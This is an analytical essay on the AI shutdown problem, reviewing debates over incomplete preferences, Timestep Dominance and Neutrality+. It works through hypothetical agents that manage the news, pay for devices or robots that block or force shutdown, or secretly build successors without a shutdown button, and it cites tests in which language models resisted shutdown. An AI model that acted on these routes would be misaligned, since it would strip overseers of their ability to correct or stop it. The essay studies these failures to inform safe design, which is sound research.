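Several runs can reveal more. Suppose the agent picks A and A-plus on Monday and, started afresh on Tuesday, picks B-plus and B. A single complete ranking could explain both days only if the agent were indifferent between A and B-plus, and between A-plus and B. But the agent prefers B-plus to B, so it would also have to prefer A to A-plus, when in fact it prefers A-plus. Petersen concludes that predicting the agent requires modelling its preferences as incomplete. The commenter who appears to be Gillen agreed about prediction but said that this doesn't help with design, because if an agent with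 complete preferences could have produced the behaviour, designers might as well build that agent.

But the pattern over several runs is also fragile. Suppose A is worth *a* dollars to the agent, B is worth *b*, each "plus" adds one dollar, and the values add up. Over the two days the agent collects 2*a* + 2*b* + 2. If it had picked B-plus and A-plus on both days, it would have collected 2*a* + 2*b* + 4. That is two dollars more, whatever *a* and *b* are, so an agent that planned both days together would not produce the pattern. The same problem arises within one day if the agent tosses a coin between the two plans and can foresee that it will. It expects *a* + *b* + 1, when it could have had *a* + *b* + 2. Gaps of this kind therefore appear only across choices that the agent does not plan together, which is a problem for anyone relying on them in an agent that plans well.

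Petersen's formal results on trammelling concern an agent that discovers options it had not thought of. If it has chosen B over A and is then unexpectedly offered A-minus, it will reliably refuse, although it has no preference between B and A-minus. To that extent, repeated choice does fill a gap in the agent's preferences. Petersen proves a limit on this for decision trees without chance events. If the options fall into classes, and each option is comparable only to those in its own class, the agent never has to favour the best option in one class over the best in another.

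Under POST, trajectories of each length form such a class. But Thornley's deployed agents choose between lotteries that mix lengths, which don't separate as clearly into classes. For example, one lottery might pay 3 whether shutdown comes early or late, another 0 if it comes early and 2 if late, and a third 1 either way. The first timestep-dominates the other two, but neither of those timestep-dominates the other. Under Neutrality+, the agent ranks all three, so they form a single class with no gaps to preserve. The theorem is sound, but it gives little assurance about the choices that matter for shutdown. Petersen writes in the comments that he has not yet worked out how an agent that combined DSM with Thornley's other principles would behave.

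Wentworth objects that DSM only moves all the trammelling to the start. If the agent chooses a plan that involves keeping people away from the button, he argues, it doesn't help that it could have chosen differently. Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans is not enough to make an agent safe. He wants gaps in the agent's preferences because they support principles like Timestep Dominance.

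This also affects Gillen's advice to designers. By Thornley's simple theorem, a useful agent with complete preferences over trajectories will, in most cases, care about how long it runs. Designers working on the shutdown problem would therefore be unhappy with any available complete ranking, even one they picked themselves. If a DSM agent did act on one of those rankings, the result would be worse than useless.

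Thornley thinks that Timestep Dominance prevents this. He argues that trammelling can turn gaps into preferences but can't reverse a preference the agent already has, and the agent already prefers leaving the button alone to giving something up to block it. To undermine that preference, the agent would first have to choose between a short trajectory and a long one when each was certain, and only later face lotteries that contain them. It would have to give some trajectories zero probability at first and a positive probability later, which a competent agent would not do. Thornley said that this thinking was new and that he was not yet confident in it. It is a good reply to the worry that repeated choices will turn the gaps into preferences, provided that the agent always has to give something up to block the button.

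Gillen and Zhi-Xuan also disagreed about what the preferences are over. Zhi-Xuan suggested that if a committed DSM agent can be represented as having complete preferences, those preferences must be over something other than trajectories. Gillen said he had been assuming preferences over final outcomes. He added that incompleteness is of little use if the preferences are over trajectories, because complete preferences over trajectories can already produce any behaviour. He has a point if a trajectory includes the agent's own actions, since designers could have the agent rank every trajectory in which it tampers with the button below every trajectory in which it doesn't. But his argument doesn't address Thornley's case for POST, which is that such an aversion would be harder to train reliably.

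### Goals that depend on context

In his quick takes, Gillen later made a broader claim that doesn't depend on money pumps. He was explaining why he no longer believed that lightly fine-tuned language models would stay safe as they became capable of research. A commenter suggested that high capability implies only a system that can pursue goals well but whose goals depend on the context, not one that pursues a single fixed goal everywhere. Gillen replied that having context-dependent goals is "an unstable state", with at least some pressure towards a single goal both during training and while the system is running.

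In one of Gillen's examples, a person who chases ice cream whenever they see it is less competent at other things, and tries to correct this when they notice it. In the other, a person who doesn't care about money on Tuesdays leaves free money lying around, is annoyed on Wednesday, and tries to change. Gillen argued that competent research requires some long-term goals, which give a system a reason to merge or remove its context-dependent goals. He said that the strength of this incentive varies between cases, and that he does not know how hard such inconsistencies are to remove.

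Gillen had applied similar reasoning to a proposal in Zhi-Xuan's paper for AI tools whose preferences are complete only locally. He expected the proposal to fail if a tool could modify or commit itself in even weak ways, though he thought separate tools with carefully bounded tasks could work.

Some commenters on the quick take doubted that capability brings so much pressure. One wrote that being extremely good at research may require goal-directed thinking but not a habit of optimising the whole universe towards a goal. Another argued that a mind could be able to apply enormous pressure to the world and decide not to. A third sided with Gillen and said such a mind would be useless to people. Someone else pointed out that researchers were already using simple prompts to get papers of roughly workshop standard from AI systems. Gillen answered that this described current systems and was no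 reason to expect them to stay tool-like once they became as goal-directed as people.

Gillen's examples are persuasive because in each of them the agent's choices set back a goal it still has later. The person who ignores money on Tuesday wants it on Wednesday. But an agent with no preference between a short trajectory and a long one won't later regret getting either. It has a reason to change only when it can consider its choices together and notice that a different combination would have been better, as in Wentworth's coin example. The pressure Gillen describes is therefore more plausible for goals that conflict between contexts than for preferential gaps as such. Neither Gillen nor those who replied to him offered an experiment that measures how strong this pressure is in trained systems.

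## Whether such an agent would still manipulate its shutdown

Zhi-Xuan expected an agent with Thornley's preferences not to manipulate its shutdown, even after committing to a plan, because it would have no preference about how long it ran. Gillen disagreed and replied with a small example, adapted from a problem that Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had raised in *Corrigibility* (2015), the paper that first posed the shutdown problem.

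### Gillen's button example

The agent first observes whether it is lucky (a 90 per cent chance) or unlucky. It can then shut itself down or carry on. There are three outcomes: L (it carries on after good luck), U (it carries on after bad luck) and S (it shuts down). The agent prefers L to U. It has a preferential gap between S and each of the other two, because S is a shorter trajectory.

Suppose the agent shuts itself down half the time, whatever it observes. Gillen points out that it could do better by always shutting down after bad luck and doing so less often after good luck. To keep the overall chance of shutdown at 50 per cent, it needs a probability q of shutting down after good luck such that

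0.1 + 0.9q = 0.5

so q is 4/9, or 44.4 per cent.

| Policy | L | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down half the time regardless | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Always after bad luck, 44.4% of the time after good luck | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The agent is as likely to shut down as before, but it has shifted some of its shutdowns from cases where it has good luck to cases where it has bad luck. Preferential gaps can leave an agent with a reason to change the circumstances in which it shuts down, even if they remove its reason to change how often it does.

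Strictly speaking, the second policy does not statewise dominate the first, though Gillen said it "should statewise dominate" it. Statewise dominance requires doing at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. Suppose the agent makes its random choices by drawing a number from 1 to 18. Under the first policy, it shuts down on 1 to 9. Under the second, it shuts down on any number after bad luck and on 1 to 8 after good luck. The policies differ in only two cases. If the agent is lucky and draws a 9, the second policy gives L instead of S. If it is unlucky and draws 10 or more, the second policy gives S instead of U. The agent has a gap between the two outcomes in each case, so the second policy never gives it an outcome it prefers.

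The overall odds improve, as five percentage points move from U to L. This is enough for Gillen's argument because Thornley's agents have preferences over lotteries, and a lottery doesn't specify which draw led to which trajectory.

Timestep Dominance leads to the same result more directly. If the agent carries on, the first policy yields L nine times in ten and the second yields it every time. If it shuts down, both yield S. The second policy therefore timestep-dominates the first. An agent that follows this principle doesn't need to lower its chance of shutdown after good luck to 44.4 per cent. It could leave that chance at half and always shut down after bad luck. The overall chance of shutdown would rise to 55 per cent, which doesn't matter to the agent, and it would carry on only after good luck.

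### Adding a cost

Thornley's usual defence is that manipulating the button carries some penalty for the agent. A penalty for each shutdown the agent triggers would not help here, because the agent triggers a shutdown half the time under both policies. But Gillen notes that the example works the same way if a person controls the button and the agent can press or disconnect it, and in that version a penalty can matter.

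Suppose people press the button half the time, regardless of the agent's luck. By the time they decide whether to press it, the agent has made one dollar. If it isn't shut down, it makes ten more with good luck and nothing more with bad luck. Before it learns its luck, it can build a device that always presses the button after bad luck and occasionally blocks a press after good luck, which produces the odds of Gillen's second policy. The agent pays for the device at the start.

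| Option | Expected total if shutdown is early | Expected total if shutdown is late | Neutrality+ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No device | $1.00 | $10.00 | 11.0 |
| Free device | $1.00 | $11.00 | 12.0 |
| Device costing 10 cents | $0.90 | $10.90 | 11.8 |
| Device costing 60 cents | $0.40 | $10.40 | 10.8 |

Under Timestep Dominance, the agent must prefer the free device to no device. If the device costs anything, this requirement no longer applies, because the agent is then worse off if shutdown is early. But Timestep Dominance doesn't forbid building the device, and under Neutrality+ the agent still builds it if it costs less than 50 cents.

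In this example, preferential gaps reduce the agent's incentive to manipulate the button. An expected utility maximizer would pay up to $4.50 to make sure that nobody pressed it, since this would raise its expected total from $5.50 to $10. A neutral agent would pay nothing for that, but it would still have a much smaller incentive to manipulate the button.

### Managing the news

Zhi-Xuan promised to think about the example and pointed out that Thornley had already discussed such cases in the original write-up, under the name "managing the news", and acknowledged them as a limitation. An agent manages the news when it arranges in advance to be shut down after bad news and to survive after good news.

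The problem also affects an older proposal, Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference, which adjusts an agent's utilities so that it expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses the button. In 2024 Thornley argued that his own proposal handled this better, because the feature that makes Armstrong's agents accept shutdown also requires them to manage the news, whereas Timestep Dominance lets an agent refrain if managing the news would involve any sacrifice. Thornley hoped that an additional principle would prevent it from doing so. His later principle, Neutrality+, prevents it only when the sacrifice is large enough.

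Thornley acknowledges this in the 2025 paper, with an example in which the agent resists shutdown instead of causing it. The agent makes a dollar at each of the first two timesteps, and at the first it learns the result of a coin toss. If the result is bad, it is shut down late and makes no more money. If the result is good, people will probably shut it down early, but it will make another three dollars if they don't. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist the agent's shutdown if the result is good. This raises the chance of a good result followed by a late shutdown from 10 to 40 per cent. Given an early shutdown, the agent's expected total is $2 with or without the robot. Given a late one, it is $2.50 without the robot and about $3.33 with it, so the agent builds the robot.

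If the robot costs a dollar, the agent doesn't build it, because building it then scores 3.33 under Neutrality+, compared with 4.5 for doing nothing. By the same arithmetic, it would still build a robot that cost 40 cents.

Thornley expects this to cause little trouble in practice, partly because the agent has to bind itself before it learns the result. Once it knows that the result is good, resisting shutdown uses resources and only changes the odds of shutdown, so a neutral agent won't do it. Binding itself in advance also takes resources, and designers can try to increase the amount it takes.

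This reply is in some tension with Thornley's answer to the money pumps, which is that an agent can make a plan and stick to it. An agent that can stick to any plan doesn't need a robot to bind it. Thornley could reply that avoiding the money pumps takes a weaker kind of resolve, where the agent only has to keep to its plan when it doesn't prefer to drop it. An agent with only this resolve would abandon a plan to resist shutdown at a cost, because it would prefer to drop the plan once it heard the news. The defence therefore works against costly manipulation if agents have only the weaker resolve and no other way to bind themselves.

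Incomplete preferences don't stop an agent from manipulating its user when doing so doesn't hinder its goal. A commenter on Thornley's 2024 post imagined a very persuasive AI system that can finish a sentence in two ways that serve its goal equally well, one of which also makes the user more reluctant to press the shutdown button. Thornley replied that the agent would choose between them at random, and so would not reliably delay shutdown. But Gillen's example shows that an agent that plans ahead can do better than choosing at random. It can discourage the user from pressing the button after good news but not after bad news, and it will never have a reason to drop this plan.

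The 2025 paper also argues that a neutral agent will bind itself in the cheapest way, which will probably be obvious. In Thornley's example, the agent can build the robot secretly for a dollar, with a 1 per cent chance of immediate shutdown, or openly for 50 cents, with a 99 per cent chance. It builds the robot openly, and people shut it down. If the cheapest way is secret, Thornley expects the agent to make a "fairly benign" commitment to shut itself down at once unless it gets the very best news. That would keep people safe in most cases, but an agent that nearly always shuts itself down is a poor solution to the shutdown problem.

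Thornley raises a further difficulty in a footnote. Before the coin toss, the agent prefers the plan of resisting if the result is good, but once the result is good, it prefers not to resist. Its preference reverses depending on whether the bad result is still possible, which violates the independence axiom. Agents that violate independence can be money-pumped, just as agents with preferential gaps can, so a neutral agent might change its preferences to avoid this. Thornley accepts that if it came to prefer resisting, it would resist. He replies that changing its preferences would probably be difficult, take substantial resources and be easy to notice.

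This partly revives Gillen's worry that a capable agent would alter the preferences its trainers gave it. Strong resolve would protect the agent from these pumps without changing its preferences, but it would also make the agent carry out its plan to resist. Thornley needs an agent that doesn't change its preferences or keep to such plans, even though this sometimes leaves it worse off.

### A successor built in secret

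A commenter on the 2024 post, evidently the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, raises another objection. He imagines an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in the long run. The agent can build a successor with the same goal and no shutdown button, either openly or in secret. Secrecy takes effort, so by Thornley's resource argument, building openly should timestep-dominate building in secret.

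Greenblatt argues that it does not. If the original agent is still running when it finishes building the successor, people can fight the successor only if they know about it. So, conditional on surviving that long, the agent may expect more paperclips if it keeps the successor secret. Once the successor exists, shutting down the original achieves little.

Thornley answered that survival would also be evidence about people. If the agent builds the successor openly and nobody shuts it down, people are probably more willing to cooperate than it had thought, which makes openness more attractive. Greenblatt replied that it is very unclear why people would have failed to act in such an unlikely case.

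To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a successor built secretly would make 60 paperclips. One built openly would make 100 if the original agent had survived because people approved, and 10 if they had merely been slow to react. Given that the agent survives, building openly is better only if the probability that people approved is more than 5/9. The probability of survival doesn't affect the choice, so even if building openly led to shutdown 99 times in 100, the agent would consider only the remaining case.

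Greenblatt also doubts that training could make an agent reason as its designers want about cases too rare to come up in training. Thornley expects the agent to learn a simple rule against giving anything up to change the odds of shutdown, and to generalise from it, but he agrees that it is unclear how often the unlikely cases will be favourable. Greenblatt presented his example as a worst case and did not claim that it was realistic, but it shows that the resource argument is not guaranteed to hold when secrecy helps the agent achieve its goal as well as avoid shutdown.

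In the 2025 paper, Thornley adds that the easiest way for an agent to make a successor is to copy itself, and that its copies would be neutral too. To make a capable successor that was not neutral, the agent would probably have to run a training process, which people could watch for, and it would face its own problem of getting the successor to do what it wanted. This is a good reason to expect most successors to be safe, but it is less reassuring about an agent that can do AI research and stands to gain from an unsafe successor.

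### Does the agent care how shutdown comes about?

In Gillen's example, S is the same outcome whether the agent shuts itself down or people do it. This fits his assumption that preferences range over final outcomes. Thornley's trajectories are sequences of states and actions, so an agent could prefer a trajectory in which people press the button to an equally long one in which it presses the button itself. Such a preference would give the agent a reason not to manage the news.

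Thornley expects trainers to try to instil an aversion to resisting shutdown, and argues that even a weak and patchy one would help. In the device example, an aversion worth more than 50 cents to the agent would keep it from blocking the button, whereas an expected utility maximizer would need one worth more than $4.50. This partly answers Gillen's complaint that incompleteness is of little use when preferences range over trajectories, because a weaker aversion may be enough for an agent with preferential gaps.

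According to Thornley's First Theorem, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the press. The theorem assumes that the agent has no aversion to manipulating the button. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad calls this assumption "Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation", meaning that the agent is indifferent between two histories that differ only in what it did when it could influence the button. Thorstad does not challenge Thornley's other assumptions, but argues that this one is less plausible once people can ask the agent to shut down.

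Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down could affect an AI agent in two ways. It is evidence that continuing may lead to disaster, so an agent that wants to avoid disaster may now prefer to shut down, even if it is indifferent to manipulation as such. And an agent that cares about people's wishes will see a difference between obeying the request and evading it. Thorstad grants that agents may not always do what people want, but thinks this is far from showing that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

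Tests of language models give this some support. Thorstad cites an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. But Thornley worries about agents with misaligned goals of their own, such as one that wants only paperclips and would not see a warning of catastrophe for people as bad news. The results are weak evidence about how such an agent would behave, because shutdown would only have interrupted a task that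 people had given the models.

Thorstad also argues that POST imposes a "high safety tax", because a longer life often lets an agent do more good. In the gridworlds, a POST agent chooses the short run half the time, however many coins the long run offers, so there is no limit to how many coins it can miss out on. Whether POST is worth this loss depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it, and Thorstad thinks the existing arguments don't settle how likely that is.

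Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also make the agent's preference about shutdown depend on what people tell it. They give the shutdown instruction lexical priority over the agent's task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for evading the instruction. This means giving up the continuity axiom. They acknowledge that such a preference is hard to learn from the data normally used to train AI systems.

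### Bounded tasks

Gillen himself suggested to Zhi-Xuan that designers could get the behaviour they want by using separate AI tools, each with its own task, and taking great care to keep the tools' preferences bounded and local. He thought this would require preferences about what happens along the way, which he said the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework does not allow. A tool might, for example, care about drafting a report by noon from the files it already has, and about nothing that happens later. It would have no reason to arrange to be running in the afternoon, though it might still have a reason to avoid shutdown before noon. Gillen did not explain how to train such a tool, and the approach is less suited to long, open-ended projects, where a capable agent would be most useful.

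Designers would also have to make sure that an agent really adopted these limits. Thornley says in a footnote that it may be hard to train an aversion to manipulating the button, and cites Peter Barnett and Gillen for two ways the training could fail. The agent might instead learn a false belief that manipulation doesn't work, and later discover the truth. Or it might learn only an "outer shell" constraint, like a person's instinctive fear of heights, which it sees as an obstacle to its goals and tries to overcome.

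Gillen's bounded tools could also overcome their limits if training left them with broader goals. Thornley hopes that a POST agent would have no reason to overcome its neutrality, because it doesn't want a longer life. But an agent that could gain from managing the news would have a reason to overcome any aversion to doing so that its trainers had added.
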